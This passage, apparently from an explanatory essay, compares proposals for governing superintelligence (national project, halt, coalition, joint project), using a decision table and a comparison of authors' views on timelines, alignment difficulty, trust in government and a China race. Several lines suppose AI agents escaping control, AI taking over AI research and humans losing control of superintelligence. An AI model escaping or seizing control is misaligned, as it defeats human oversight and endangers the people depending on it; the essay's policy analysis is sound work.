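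|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy | 6% | 2% | Never | *h* > 0.83 |
| Extra months could matter a lot | 30% | 15% | *q* > 0.4 | *h* > 0.17 |
| Probably takes decades | 90% | 85% | Never | *h* > 0.08 |

As a way to reduce these risks, a national project makes sense only in the middle row. An optimist gains too little from the extra time to justify the political danger, and a pessimist doesn't think the extra time is enough. (An optimist might still want the project for another reason, such as keeping the technology from terrorists.)

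Timelines matter because they change *q* and *h*. Suppose superintelligence is so close that a halt has a 10 percent chance of holding (*h* = 0.1). Someone in the middle row would then prefer a national project with an even chance of slowing down, if the government could set one up in time. Someone in the bottom row would still try the halt. With several years to negotiate, *h* might rise to 0.5, and the person in the middle row would then prefer a halt even to a project that was certain to slow down.

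A disagreement about alignment can also look like a disagreement about government. Suppose two people agree that if humans keep control of superintelligence, there is a 40 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship. One thinks humans have a 95 percent chance of keeping control, so she sees a 38 percent risk of dictatorship and a 5 percent risk of losing control. The other puts the chance of keeping control at 30 percent, so he sees a 12 percent risk of dictatorship and a 70 percent risk of losing control. She will talk mostly about dictatorship and he mostly about extinction, although they distrust politicians equally.

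### Where the main authors stand

The table compares authors on the four dividing questions. "Unknown" marks a gap in the evidence and doesn't mean the person has no view.

| Author and preferred plan | How soon? | How hard is alignment? | Trust a government with sole control? | Is there a race with China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (national project) | AGI by 2027, then superintelligence | Hard, but months of automated research could achieve a lot | More than a private company | Yes, and a short lead could be decisive |
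| Amodei (coalition with private labs) | Soon, with agents perhaps escaping control by March 2027 | Uncertain, but the odds are good | No | Autocracies would continue if democracies stopped |
| Kokotajlo (deal with China) | AI probably takes over AI research in 2027 | Probably more than a year | Unknown | Chinese progress depends largely on American progress |
| Christiano (pause until labs are secure) | One in three within a year | No current approach has better than even odds | Unknown | Fears Chinese theft, otherwise unknown |
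| Barnett and Scher (halt) | Years to decades | Could take decades | No | China would respond to an American project |
| Tegmark (tool AI) | Unknown | Far from solved | Unknown | A suicide race that both sides could avoid |
| MacAskill (joint project) | Unknown | Companies are likelier to solve it than he once thought | Not one country's | Unknown |
| Hadshar and Davidson (probably several labs) | Unknown | Less than 10 percent risk of doom from misaligned AI | No | A merger would probably intensify it |
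| Thierer (no state control) | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Beliefs about timelines and the difficulty of alignment explain part of the divide, including why Barnett and Scher want a halt and Aschenbrenner wants a national project. But Hadshar and Davidson share some of MacAskill's optimism about alignment and still disagree with him about giving one project a monopoly.

People who expect the same danger can also differ on whether to work against it from inside or outside an AI developer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano has joined the board of one of those developers, while Kokotajlo, who used to work there, tries to influence it from outside. Each choice depends on whether a board member can persuade a company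 to stop, as well as on a forecast.

Others disagree about how harmful stopping AI development would be. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) complains that many people worry too much about overregulation. She thinks a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear that it would to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

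Suppose someone in the middle row thinks a successful halt has a 20 percent chance of never ending, and that this would be as bad as the other catastrophes. The risk under a successful halt then rises from 5 to 25 percent, and the halt beats a private race only if its chance of holding is above 50 percent, rather than 17 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every technical estimate and still be in different camps because one of them fears permanent stagnation.

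*DW11's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's cofounders. The letter shows that many people who build frontier AI want the government to help make a slowdown possible, but not that they want it to own or command the labs. We also can't tell from the number of signatures what share of their colleagues agree.

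The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite is also limited evidence, because its estimate of the danger doesn't show whom AI researchers would put in charge. Testing how much technical beliefs drive support for nationalization would require surveying safety researchers about their timelines, their view of alignment and their preferred form of control, and comparing the answers.
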